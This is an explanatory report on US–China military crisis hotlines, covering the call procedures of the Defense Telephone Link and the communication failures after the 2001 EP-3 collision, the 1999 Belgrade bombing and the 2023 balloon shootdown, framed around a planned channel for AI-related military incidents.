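# Chinese military skepticism toward crisis hotlines and its effect on US–China military AI talks

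## What communication channels do the two militaries have, and how is a call arranged?

U.S. and Chinese forces often encounter each other in the air and waters of the Western Pacific. Since the late 1990s, the two governments have established telephone links, written rules and regular meetings to keep an accident there from escalating. But American officials failed to reach their Chinese counterparts by phone after a mid-air collision in 2001, and again after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. In September 2026, the two governments nonetheless agreed to set up another channel, for incidents involving artificial intelligence, and their militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026).

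An uncrewed American aircraft controlled by AI could misjudge its distance from a Chinese patrol ship and strike it. Whether anyone in Beijing would answer a call about such an incident depends in large part on things that have little to do with AI, such as who may call whom, under what rules, and whether the person who answers has the authority to make decisions.

### Hotlines, confidence-building and two ideas of a crisis

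A hotline is a direct communication link that two governments or militaries agree on in advance for urgent use. The idea comes from the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow both wanted to avoid nuclear escalation, but difficulty communicating made that harder (Stanley Center, 2020). In June 1963, they signed a memorandum to set up a direct link. The United States thought at the time that both sides should generally keep the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy (Atomic Archive, *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*).

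The wider term "confidence-building measure" covers any voluntary step, such as giving notice of an exercise or agreeing on rules of conduct, that lowers the risk of one side misreading the other. American and Chinese officers have tended to disagree about where confidence comes from. Chen Zhou, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, said in 2011 that Western militaries treat transparency as the premise for trust, while the PLA requires trust first. His remark appears in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a January 2015 Congressional Research Service report that is still one of the fuller histories of these channels.

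Crisis management means keeping an incident from escalating, while crisis prevention means removing the causes of incidents. Chinese officials count American operations near China among those causes, and in their view a better hotline does nothing to stop those operations. Both ideas appeared in accounts of a May 2026 meeting between officers from the two countries in Honolulu. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026), the headquarters for American forces in the region, described the meeting as a discussion between operators about reducing the risk of unsafe and unprofessional encounters. The Chinese navy said in a release, reported in *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication* (Jiang, 2026), that communication helps both sides avoid miscalculation. It also objected to "close-in reconnaissance", meaning US surveillance flights and voyages in international airspace and waters near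 China's coast.

The two governments can both agree to "prevention" and mean quite different things by it. Kurt Campbell, a former senior American diplomat for Asia, wrote in 2014 that crisis prevention was one of the American goals in maritime incidents, whereas China aimed to limit US military operations and deployments.

### The channels

In rough order of age, the main channels are these.

- The leaders' line connects the top of the two governments. It existed by the time of the 2001 collision, which the Congressional Research Service cites as showing its limits. A 2024 survey of Chinese hotlines, China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, counts direct access to the political leadership as its strength and slow bureaucratic approval as its weakness.

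- The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement dates from January 1998, when Defense Secretary William Cohen signed it in Beijing. It provides for meetings about safety at sea and in the air. The Congressional Research Service sums it up as an agreement "to talk about talking", since it contains nothing on communication during a crisis. At a 2010 session the American side complained of dangerous manoeuvres by Chinese ships and aircraft; the Chinese side complained of reconnaissance, and held that any collision would be the United States' fault. The meetings go on. The Honolulu session in May 2026 was one of them, and another took place in Shanghai on November 18–20, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

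- The Defense Policy Coordination Talks began in December 2006, after a special dialogue in 2005 that was meant to get around an impasse in the maritime meetings. They are an annual conversation about policy between defense officials, and the nineteenth round took place in Washington in December 2025.

- The Defense Telephone Link is the secure line between the two defense establishments, and the one that matters most here. The Pentagon formally proposed it in February 2004. The PLA gave no positive signal until June 2007, and the two sides signed an agreement in February 2008. That May the American commander in the Pacific used it to speak with a deputy chief of the Chinese general staff about flying earthquake relief to Sichuan. But when Chinese vessels harassed American surveillance ships in March 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not use it, and the Congressional Research Service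 dates the PLA's agreement to actually use the link to May 2011. The Obama administration then took to using it for routine conversations as well, which departs from the 1963 idea of a line reserved for emergencies.

- Two memoranda of November 2014 cover notification of major military activities and rules of behavior for encounters in the air and at sea. Under the notification memorandum the two sides tell each other about major policy and strategy documents and invite observers to exercises. The encounters memorandum rests on existing international rules, such as the collision regulations that apply to all ships, and leaves open the old dispute over whether foreign militaries may operate in a country's exclusive economic zone, which reaches 200 nautical miles from its coast.

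- The joint staff dialogue mechanism links the American Joint Staff with its Chinese equivalent. The two top officers signed it in Beijing on August 15, 2017, and American officials told U.S. Indo-Pacific Command that direct contact at the three-star level would reduce the risk of miscalculation.

- The Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group held its fourth meeting in Washington on November 2–3, 2026. Its subject is the channels themselves. The Pentagon's summary, carried in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), mentions discussion of additional channels and of ways to communicate quickly.

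- In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, spoke with General Wu Yanan, who led the PLA's Southern Theater Command. Commanders at this level are close to the forces that might collide. China Brief treated the call as progress, but classed a standing hotline between theater commanders as an aspiration without precedent.

Most of these channels are scheduled meetings, such as the one held in Shanghai every other November, which can't help an officer respond to a collision in the middle of the night. In an emergency, the available channels are the leaders' line, the Defense Telephone Link, and any personal contact the Paparo call may have opened. The meetings are also sometimes interrupted. In *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren’t Talking Much Anymore* (2021), Paul Haenle, a former White House China director, counted 41 military exchanges in 2014 and fewer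 than 20 a year under the first Trump administration. He also noted that, as of August 2021, the public record showed no meeting on crisis management for more than nine months.

Written rules also have limits. On September 15, 2015, two Chinese jets crossed roughly 500 feet in front of an American RC-135 surveillance aircraft over the Yellow Sea, and the crew called the intercept unsafe. Three days later, according to The Diplomat's *No More Dangerous Intercepts for US, China Miltary Aircraft?* (2015), the two governments finished signing rules for such encounters. Senator John McCain took the intercept as a sign that China felt emboldened, but a Pentagon spokesman said Chinese pilots had become safer and more professional over the previous year. One intercept can't settle which of them was right, particularly one that happened before the air rules took effect.

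### Arranging a call on the Defense Telephone Link

The procedure for a call is set out in a later annex to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014). The memorandum came with two annexes, one on policy documents and one on observing exercises, and neither covers telephone calls. American officials had said they would give priority to a further annex on ballistic missile launches, but the one that followed covers military crises and the telephone. Officials signed it on September 18, 2015, according to *China, US seal defense agreements* (Zhang, 2015), around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington.

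The USC US-China Institute hosts the text. An ordinary call runs as follows.

1. The side that wants the call sends a written proposal. On the American side this is the job of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and on the Chinese side the 2014 memorandum gives it to the defense ministry's Foreign Affairs Office. The proposal names the caller and the official he or she wants to reach, with their titles, and gives the reason for the call. It also specifies a secure voice call, a video call or an ordinary line, and offers a date and time plus an alternative.
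2. The proposing side gives 48 hours' notice, and the two sides settle who will speak and when.
3. The receiving side replies in writing within 24 hours of getting the request. The reply may be yes or no.
4. If the two officials can't find a time that suits both, either side may delegate the call or propose someone else, including someone more junior.
5. The call takes place, preferably within 48 hours of the first proposal.

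If the Pentagon proposes a call at noon on a Monday, the Chinese reply is due by noon on Tuesday, and the call should take place around noon on Wednesday. That timetable is reasonable for two ministers who want to discuss a visit but far too slow for a collision, so the annex makes an exception: "During a crisis, a call may be requested without advance notice." If the requested official is unavailable in a crisis, another may step in so that the response comes in time. If the secure link is down, the two sides should consider using an ordinary telephone.

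The crisis exception removes only the requirement for 48 hours' notice. The annex sets no shorter deadline for replying in a crisis, so a Chinese office that took 23 hours to answer an urgent American request would still be within the ordinary limit. The annex ties its scope to the 2008 agreement on the link but does not otherwise define a crisis, and it gives neither side the power to declare one. If an American commander considers a drone strike on a patrol ship a crisis, but his Chinese counterpart considers it an American provocation that calls for a diplomatic protest, the two sides are left with consultation, the memorandum's general remedy for disagreements.

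Under the annex that governs the Defense Telephone Link, a caller gives 48 hours' notice before an ordinary call, and 48 hours is also the preferred time for completing one. The window for a response is 24 hours, and the notice requirement doesn't apply in a crisis. Some accounts reduce these terms to a "48-hour response window". China Brief uses the phrase and applies it to the line between the two leaders as well, which the annex doesn't cover. It concludes that only the local lines between Chinese and Indian units on their disputed border work without a 48-hour protocol. China Brief may still be right about practice, since an office that needs several layers of approval can easily take two days. But then the delay comes from the approvals, and diplomats couldn't shorten it by negotiating away a 48-hour rule for crises, because there is no such rule.

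The larger weakness is that neither side has to answer. The annex operates "on voluntary basis" and uses "should" in nearly all its provisions. A written refusal within 24 hours fully complies with it. Not replying falls short of the annex's terms but carries no penalty, and either government may leave the whole memorandum by giving written notice. The American text of 1963 dealt with how fast a message could travel. Messages can now travel quickly enough, but the receiving side can still choose whether to take them.

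An annual review puts some mild pressure on a side that refuses a call. Under the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, the two offices are supposed to review how many notifications and calls they made and discuss the circumstances of every call that either side proposed, which should include calls that never took place. The two sides may then issue a joint public statement if they agree on one. An official can therefore raise an unanswered call at the review, though possibly eleven months after it was proposed.

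### Who is at the Chinese end

A caller must ask for a specific person, and it is hard to know whom to ask for on the Chinese side. The US secretary of defense directs the forces under the president. China's defense minister is his counterpart in protocol, but has no operational command and mainly handles relations with foreign militaries. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that Xi chairs, commands the PLA.

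This led to a public dispute in 2021. Haenle says Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried three times, without success, to arrange talks with General Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the commission. Chinese media accused Austin of ignoring protocol because he had not asked for the defense minister, Wei Fenghe. Protocol was probably not the only obstacle, since an earlier defense secretary, James Mattis, had met Xu three years before. But the dispute shows that asking for a commander instead of the minister, an officer whose role is mainly diplomatic, gives Beijing a procedural reason to decline.

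The minister's standing has slipped further since then. In early 2015 he was one of eleven members of the commission, along with the heads of the navy, the air force and the missile force. By 2024 the minister, Admiral Dong Jun, had no seat on it, and China Brief judged that he had no real decision-making power. Dong was still minister when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met him in October 2025, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). (The Department of War is the Pentagon's current name for itself.)

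The commission's Office for International Military Cooperation handles the traffic. It runs the PLA's dealings with foreign militaries and has taken over the Foreign Affairs Office's former seat at the policy talks. Its deputy director, Major General Ye Jiang, led the Chinese side in December 2025. Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy director of the office's bureau for the Americas and Oceania, led it at the working group in November 2026. These are the people an American official is likely to know. They can pass on a request for a call, but they are unlikely to be able to commit the forces involved in an incident to anything.

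Xi's purges of senior officers have emptied most of the Central Military Commission, China's supreme military command body. On August 28, 2026, China removed Zhang Youxia, its second-in-command, and Liu Zhenli from the state Central Military Commission, the government counterpart of the party commission. That left two active members, down from seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). Liu had headed the joint staff, the Chinese side of the 2017 mechanism. The remaining members are Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, a vice chairman who also holds a post overseeing military discipline. The party raised Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo on October 29, according to Wu (2026), in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*. Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, counted 33 expulsions from the party that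 day and reported that only two of the seven seats were filled in early November.

A US defense secretary who wants to reach a member of the commission other than Xi has only one general to call, which probably makes it harder to get an answer in an emergency. The annex's provision for substitutes also depends on having other officers who can speak with some authority, and there are few of them. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that newly promoted generals had taken charge of key commands, but that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many other senior posts. An acting officer has good reason not to improvise on a call with the Americans. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* lists highly centralized decision-making under Xi and a reluctance to pass bad news upward among the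 Chinese system's weaknesses in a crisis, and the purges are very unlikely to have fixed either.

They have not stopped the meetings, however. The working group met in Washington four days after the October expulsions, and the maritime talks went ahead in Shanghai two weeks later. On November 13, a Chinese defense spokesman was asked about reports that the US defense secretary might soon visit and said that China values strategic communication with the American military, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). The staff who arrange calls are in place and talking to each other, but people several ranks above them decide whether a call gets through in a crisis, and there are now far fewer people at that level.

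## What happened when Washington tried to call Beijing in 2001 and 2023?

The two best-known failures had different causes, though people often tell them as one story in which a hotline rings in Beijing and nobody answers. In 2001 the two militaries had no hotline. When Washington requested a call in 2023, the Chinese defense ministry turned it down, even though a hotline now existed, and gave a reason a few days later. A fix for one failure would not necessarily have helped with the other.

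### The first day, April 1, 2001

At 9:07 on a Sunday morning in April 2001, a US Navy EP-3, a slow propeller-driven reconnaissance plane, collided with a Chinese F-8 fighter about 70 miles off Hainan, an island province in southern China. The fighter crashed and its pilot died. The EP-3 fell thousands of feet before Lieutenant Shane Osborn regained control. He landed it at Lingshui, a Chinese naval air base on Hainan, 26 minutes after the collision. China has always maintained that the American plane turned into the fighter. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) concluded that the Chinese pilot had apparently misjudged a close pass.

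The two governments had been complaining to each other about these encounters for months. Washington formally protested dangerous intercepts on December 28, 2000. Admiral Dennis Blair, then head of US Pacific Command, told The Wire China (2026) that he had the defense attaché in Beijing deliver another warning a few weeks before the collision. He never learned whether it went beyond that first meeting. Tang Jiaxuan, then China's foreign minister, writes in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (2009) that China had objected to the flights many times and that the Americans did not listen. Both governments could deliver complaints outside a crisis, but neither got what it wanted by doing so.

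Osborn says he radioed on the emergency frequency for permission to land and got no reply, which would make his the first unanswered call of the crisis. China insisted that the crew had never asked. Darryl Johnson, a senior State Department official for East Asia, said in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) that Washington never confirmed that the message had been sent and received. He added that the base may not have been monitoring that frequency.

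The crew radioed Pacific Command in Hawaii, which alerted the US embassy in Beijing. Ambassador Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral and naval aviator who had run Pacific Command before Blair, went to the embassy and started calling the Chinese foreign ministry. These were ordinary telephone calls, because the two countries did not agree on the Defense Telephone Link until 2008. The ministry was "not accepting any calls", Prueher said in an oral history for Georgetown University. He told Secretary of State Colin Powell by phone that nobody was answering, and kept trying.

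It was a Sunday, when the Chinese bureaucracy essentially closes, American officials told the Los Angeles Times for *Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours*. Johnson thought the foreign ministry had nothing like the State Department's round-the-clock operations center. He later heard that President Jiang Zemin and much of the top leadership had spent the morning outside the capital, planting trees for Arbor Day.

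When Beijing did not reply, the Americans went public. Tang records that Pacific Command posted a short account on its website at 3 p.m. Beijing time, six hours after the collision, and complains that it did not mention the Chinese pilot. According to Johnson, Chinese officials resented the announcement and thought the matter belonged at a much higher level, perhaps between the presidents. That complaint is slightly odd, since China's foreign ministry was not taking the ambassador's calls. The silence made things worse because it led the Americans to issue a statement that offended the people they were trying to reach.

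The ministry made contact that evening. Johnson puts the first meeting at 7 p.m., while Prueher remembers an urgent summons at about 9. The delay was therefore between ten and twelve hours, which fits the "almost half a day" that the Los Angeles Times reported within days.

When Prueher arrived, the ministry had already chosen Assistant Foreign Minister Zhou Wenzhong to meet him and had settled its position. Prueher recalls that Zhou accused the United States of invading Chinese airspace, ramming a Chinese plane and landing without permission, and demanded an apology and reparations. Prueher disagreed with every point. By the time the ambassador had someone to talk to, Beijing was very close to publishing its version. China announced the collision to the public at roughly 10 p.m., about 13 hours after it happened.

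Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counselor, remembers a much longer wait, saying in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026) that the Chinese took three days to respond. That is about how long the Americans waited to see the crew, which was the first thing they had asked for. He can't mean the first meeting, which Tang also dates to April 1.

### What Beijing knew

Some years later, at a seminar in Beijing about the incident, Blair learned that five reports had gone from Hainan to the capital. He named four of the senders: the PLA Navy, the local army commander, the senior party official and the governor. The reports all disagreed, and officials in Beijing needed time to work out what had happened.

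Ted Gong, an American consular officer sent to Hainan, saw the same problem there. He could reach top officials in Washington almost at once, but the Chinese officials he met told him that they had no telephone line to Beijing and didn't know exactly what people in Beijing were doing.

In *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis*, James Mulvenon, an analyst of the Chinese military, reasons that the Chinese account of the 2001 collision began at the Lingshui base, with the surviving Chinese pilot and the ground controllers who had followed the fighters on radar. He could not tell whether it then went up through the regional air force and military headquarters or straight to the General Staff Department. Either way, he thinks it probably reached civilians only near the top, perhaps passing from the Central Military Commission to the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making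 body. Officers at every level had a reason to make the story more favorable, and a civilian who doubted it would have had to accuse the military of lying without any evidence. Mulvenon's account is an informed guess, based largely on how the military was organized.

Beijing could receive five conflicting reports and still depend on the military for its account of the collision, because the reports didn't all cover the same subject. A governor could report that an American plane had landed on his island, but only the PLA had the radar tracks and the surviving pilot, so Beijing had one source on who hit whom. The confusion also can't explain much beyond the first day, because Xinhua carried the core of the Chinese version on April 1 and the government kept to it until the end.

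Moriarty thought some Chinese diplomats began to doubt that version at one meeting, when Prueher used his hands to show why a slow plane flying parallel to a fighter, 300 meters away, could not have turned and hit it. The diplomats looked shocked, and Moriarty was convinced they had realized that the PLA had deceived them. This is weak evidence, because he was judging by their expressions from across a large room.

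If someone at the foreign ministry had picked up at ten that morning, Prueher would probably have reached an official who knew less than he did. That official could still have promised to find out how the crew were, but the ministry could not always keep its promises. Johnson says it told the Americans that they could see the crew on the second day, and the officer in charge on Hainan refused. Brigadier General Neal Sealock, the defense attaché, got in to see the crew at around midnight on April 3, about 63 hours after the collision. He had 40 minutes with them, with Chinese officials in the room.

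### Did Bush call Jiang?

The leaders' line existed in 2001. Bush heard about the collision at Camp David at about 9:15 on Saturday night, Washington time, roughly an hour after it happened. According to Digital Journal's *White House Called Friends Of Bush Sr. For Advice*, Newsweek reported that he and his aides discussed using the White House hotline to Beijing but decided a call would be premature. At the end of the month, Cole (2001), in *China*, a short item on the military news site StrategyPage, reported that Bush considered his decision not to telephone Jiang the key to the crew's release, because a call would have made Jiang appear to be giving in to pressure.

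According to later accounts, Bush tried repeatedly to get through. Michael Green, who worked on Asia in Bush's National Security Council, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023) that the president made 12 attempts. A 2021 article in The Wire China, citing Bush's memoir, puts the number at around 12 over several days. Dennis Wilder, who ran China analysis at the CIA during the crisis, remembers White House frustration that neither Jiang nor the foreign and defense ministers would get on the phone.

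These accounts may describe different days. A decision to wait on Saturday night is compatible with a dozen attempts later in the week. Cole's item is harder to reconcile with the others, but it is a single secondhand report, and the White House, which had just got its crew back, had a reason to say it had chosen not to call. The number 12 may rest on the memoir alone, since Green may have taken it from there. Bush probably did try to call after the first night. None of these accounts makes clear whether he used the leaders' line or had his staff request a call another way, and none reports that the two presidents spoke.

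Powell also tried to call Vice Premier Qian Qichen, whom he had met in Washington the month before, but Qian would not come to the phone. Newsweek places the refusal in the first days of the crisis, while Johnson connects it with Qian's departure for Latin America with Jiang on April 4. Powell then wrote letters instead.

### Eleven days to a letter

The two sides were in contact from the first evening onward, but they had difficulty with the substance of their talks. Zhou and Prueher met again on April 2. That day Bush said publicly that he was troubled by the lack of a timely response and, according to a White House transcript (2001), demanded prompt access to the crew. The U.S. Institute of Peace (2019) argues that bad management of the incident, rather than the collision itself, caused the diplomatic dilemma. It blames Bush's strong public statement, the deployment of three American destroyers,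 and China's delay in releasing the crew. Washington soon withdrew the destroyers, and on April 3 the *People's Daily* welcomed the withdrawal as a positive gesture.

On April 4 Jiang left on a 13-day tour of Latin America and put Vice President Hu Jintao in charge of the matter. Tang himself met Prueher that day and told him that the United States bore full responsibility, that its attitude since the collision had been wrong, and that it had to apologize before any release and stop surveillance along China's coast. That evening Powell sent a letter to Qian through the Chinese ambassador in Washington, which the Congressional Research Service calls an apparent turning point. Qian replied on April 6, and officials on both sides began exchanging drafts of a letter that Prueher would sign.

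Several useful messages traveled by less official routes:

- In Chile, Jiang remarked that people who bump into each other in the street say "excuse me". Wilder's analysts told Bush that Jiang was signaling he could accept less than a formal apology.
- Prueher doubted that the foreign ministry was passing his words upward. He went through two acquaintances with access to the leadership, the party official Dai Bingguo and the banker Liu Mingkang. He called these routes the "capillaries" of the system, and he admits he doesn't know which of them worked.
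- Kenneth Lieberthal, who had advised President Clinton on China, happened to be in Beijing. He told Prueher that China would never admit fault. Prueher, who had spent two days arguing about it, got Powell's permission to drop the subject.

The two sides settled on April 11, six days before Jiang was scheduled to return from abroad. This conflicts with Johnson's memory that the process virtually stopped while Jiang was away and resumed when he came home on about April 9. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the wording was nearly complete by April 6, and that it took five more days to persuade the Chinese that they would get nothing better.

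In the letter *Amb. Prueher to Foreign Minister Tang (EP-3 Incident), 2001*, Prueher wrote that the Americans were "very sorry" for the loss suffered by the Chinese people and the pilot's family, and "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. He accepted no blame for the collision. He also agreed to a meeting on April 18 and acknowledged that China intended to bring up American reconnaissance flights there. Tang presented the letter at home as an apology, while Bush's officials said it was not one. The crew flew out on the morning of April 12, after 11 days in detention.

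The Pentagon suggested meeting under the 1998 maritime agreement, the one forum the two militaries had agreed on for this kind of accident. China refused to hold the April meeting under that agreement and ruled out talks between the two militaries. A foreign ministry official led the Chinese side, opposite a Pentagon delegation. Green has since described the agreement as a way for the American commander in the Pacific to reach his Chinese counterpart quickly, but it made no provision for calls in a crisis. American reconnaissance flights resumed on May 7, and the last pieces of the dismantled EP-3 were returned in July.

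### Beijing closes the meetings, August 2022

The second episode began six months before the balloon, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on August 2–3, 2022. On August 5 China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures. The three military measures cancelled talks between theater commanders, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the meetings under the maritime agreement. The other five suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, transnational crime, criminal legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants.

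China left the Defense Telephone Link off the list, so it formally stayed in service after China shut down the meetings where officers discuss safety and review past calls. The defense chiefs also kept meeting. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin saw his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia on November 22, about ten weeks before the balloon crisis. President Biden and Xi Jinping met that month too, and announced that their governments would resume a range of the dialogues China had shut down, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*. The three military dialogues did not resume.

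### The call of February 4, 2023

The balloon entered American airspace on January 28, 2023, and crossed the country over the following week. Washington called it a surveillance craft, while Beijing said it was a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course.

Diplomats from the two countries kept talking throughout the 2023 balloon incident. On February 1, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and his deputy, Wendy Sherman, raised the balloon with the senior official at the Chinese embassy. On February 3, Blinken telephoned Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official, to say he was postponing a trip to Beijing. According to the Chinese account, Wang urged both sides to communicate promptly and avoid misjudgments.

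On February 4, an American F-22 shot the balloon down off South Carolina. The Pentagon immediately requested a call between Austin and Wei, but China refused, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's defense minister snubs US counterpart over balloon shooting* (2023). The Pentagon disclosed the refusal on February 7. On February 9, Senior Colonel Tan Kefei, a spokesman for the Chinese defense ministry, said China had refused because the United States had used force against a civilian airship, set a very bad precedent, and failed to create a "proper atmosphere" for dialogue between the two militaries.

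Beijing's stated reason for refusing the call was the American action that the call was meant to discuss. Tan did not say that Wei was unavailable or that the line was down. He also did not repeat the 2021 complaint that the Americans had asked for the wrong person, which did not apply because Austin had asked for the defense minister this time.

The Chinese position has some merit. The Pentagon asked for the call after the missile had hit, when Wei could no longer influence anything. Washington had also called off the most important scheduled meeting between the two governments a day earlier, so both sides were withholding contact to show displeasure. But neither point makes the refusal useful to China, because Wei could have used the call to deliver Tan's complaint to Austin himself, five days sooner.

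Beijing also risked little by refusing the call about the balloon, which had no crew. Nobody had died, and no Chinese forces were nearby. Beijing would have had more to lose by refusing if a collision had left survivors in the water, so the balloon case is limited evidence of how it would respond to a real accident.

Biden may also have tried to reach Xi during the balloon crisis. Wilder says the president asked for contact many times and never got it, but Wilder had left government by then, and his is the only account here of repeated requests.

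### "It just rang"

Many people know the balloon call from the Associated Press story *'It just rang'* (Knickmeyer, 2023), which opens with the balloon but takes its headline quotation from an account of an earlier crisis. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. "No one answered. It just rang," recalled Rand Corporation analyst Kristen Gunness, who was advising the head of the US Navy at the time of the crisis. Officials from the two militaries talked some 24 hours later.

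Even the 2009 call is a little uncertain, because Robert Gates, then defense secretary, did not use the Defense Telephone Link during that confrontation. Gunness may have meant a different line, or an attempt by more junior officials to set up a call.

Press and official accounts soon confused declining a call with not answering it. The Christian Science Monitor wrote that Austin's call "went unanswered", then a few lines later that Wei had declined it. Ely Ratner, the Pentagon's senior official for the region, told a Senate committee that the PLA was "not answering that call". He was speaking figuratively, but anyone who takes the phrase literally will look for the fault in the phone link instead of in the decision to decline.

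David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 link for the Pentagon, says Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked Americans who called with holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they said they would check with their leadership and call back, but then did not.

A duty officer might solve the problem of unanswered calls, but if staff answer and can't get a decision, someone with authority has to be within reach. Neither change would have put Wei on the line in February 2023, because his side received the request and refused it.

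A caller also learns more from a refusal than from silence. In 2001 the White House asked the CIA whether the collision was a deliberate test of a new president, and Beijing's silence did not help answer the question. In 2023 Austin at least knew that China had received his request and was declining to talk. But he still could not use the link for its purpose, which is to ask Wei a question or correct a false report.

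### The silence until November

Diplomatic contact recovered fairly soon. Blinken met Wang in Munich on February 18 and made his postponed trip to Beijing in June. There he asked China to reopen the military channels, but it did not agree.

By June, Beijing was giving a different reason for refusing talks. Li Shangfu had replaced Wei as defense minister in March, and the United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. Beijing pointed to those sanctions when Li declined a formal meeting with Austin in Singapore that month, though the two men shook hands at a dinner. The sanctions gave Beijing a standing reason to refuse, whereas a poor atmosphere after a shootdown might have passed in weeks.

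Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on November 15, 2023, 284 days after Austin's request. They agreed to resume high-level military communication, the policy talks, the maritime meetings and calls between theater commanders. The top American officer, General Charles Brown, spoke with General Liu Zhenli by video on December 21. Austin did not hold a call with a Chinese defense minister until April 16, 2024, more than 14 months after the balloon came down. He spoke with Dong Jun, the second minister to hold the post since Wei.

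### The two cases side by side

| | 2001 collision | 2023 balloon |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Ordinary calls from the US embassy to the foreign ministry | Request for a secure call between defense chiefs |
| Delay | 10 to 12 hours to a first meeting; about 63 hours to see the crew | Refusal public within three days; over 14 months to the next call between defense chiefs |
| Stated reason | None at the time for the first day's silence | The US had not created a "proper atmosphere" |
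| Outcome | Letter of regret; crew released after 11 days | No call; leaders agreed to reopen military channels in November 2023 |

A working military line does not guarantee a conversation, as Austin found in 2023. Prueher and Zhou settled the 2001 incident in 11 days without such a line, so governments don't always need one to resolve a dangerous incident.

The 2001 and 2023 calls aren't enough to tell how often China answers or whether things are getting worse. Both are famous because they failed, and successful calls, like the one in 2008 about flying earthquake relief to Sichuan, attract much less attention. Between the two calls, China changed its leader, the channel changed from a diplomatic one to a military one, and the stakes fell from 24 detained people to a wrecked balloon. Any of these differences could explain the different responses. Prueher, Wilder and Moriarty all think a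 repeat of 2001 would be harder to resolve today, while Blair expects that neither side would see any advantage in escalating.

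## When does China answer, and what explains its silences?

The PLA sometimes requests calls, as it did on December 31, 2020, when American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared a US attack. Its officers on the Indian border can also call their Indian counterparts directly. Any explanation of why Beijing turned Austin down in 2023 has to account for these contacts.

### Belgrade, May 1999

On the night of May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American plane bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 other people. The US government blamed an outdated map. Protesters in China besieged the US embassy and burned the US consul general's residence in Chengdu.

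After the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Clinton wanted to apologize to Jiang Zemin by phone. The leaders' hotline was about a year old and working. Clinton had used it in 1998 to ask Jiang to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons (Chen 2023, *A Crisis in Communication*). This time Jiang did not come to the phone. A few days after the bombing, reporters asked whether he was snubbing the president. White House spokesman Joe Lockhart replied that Clinton had sent a message offering to talk whenever Jiang was ready.

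On May 13 the Chinese ambassador, Li Zhaoxing, visited the White House to say that Jiang was ready, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Calls Kosovo Crisis 'Crucial Test'*. The two presidents spoke on the night of May 14. Clinton had requested the call, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000). Stanley Roth, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, called the delay "inexplicable" in testimony to Congress (USC US-China Institute, *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing*, 1999).

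Jiang's silence is easier to explain than Roth allowed. Roth complained in the same testimony that Chinese state media had held back the American apologies for several crucial days. If Jiang had taken Clinton's call during those days, he would have been accepting an apology that state media had not yet reported to the public. By later accounts, he also avoided using the line while the Politburo Standing Committee worked out a common position. Still, an apology from an American president is about the easiest call a Chinese leader could take, and Clinton waited roughly a week for Jiang to take it.

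### The calls of late 2020

General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, listed his contacts with the PLA by date in a memorandum to Congress, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*. In August 2020 the PLA delivered several formal protests about American operations near China. Chinese scholars were saying the Trump administration might provoke a conflict to win the November election, and in mid-September PLA officials said their leaders were still worried about this.

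Milley later testified that troubling intelligence about Chinese fears had prompted both of his calls that winter to General Li Zuocheng, the head of the PLA's joint staff, according to the George Herald's *Top US general says Trump never intended to attack China* (2021). His message was that the United States was not going to attack. The contacts went like this:

- On October 22, Defense Secretary Mark Esper told Milley to get in touch with Li. Milley's staff began arranging a call on October 26, and the generals spoke on October 30.
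- On November 3, Milley's staff asked for another call on November 18. No such call appears among the four he lists with Li.
- On December 14, the PLA refused to attend a meeting under the maritime agreement. Chen puts this down to a dispute over the agenda.
- On December 31, the PLA asked for a call on January 8 or 15. The two men spoke on January 8.

The PLA asked for the January call six days before the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, and the two sides had confirmed it by January 4, so the dates don't support Chen's account that Milley called because of the attack. Chen may well be right that Li took the call because Beijing was unsure where American politics was heading, but that worry was months old by then. The PLA's request was not entirely spontaneous, since on December 22 American officials had started trying to arrange another call.

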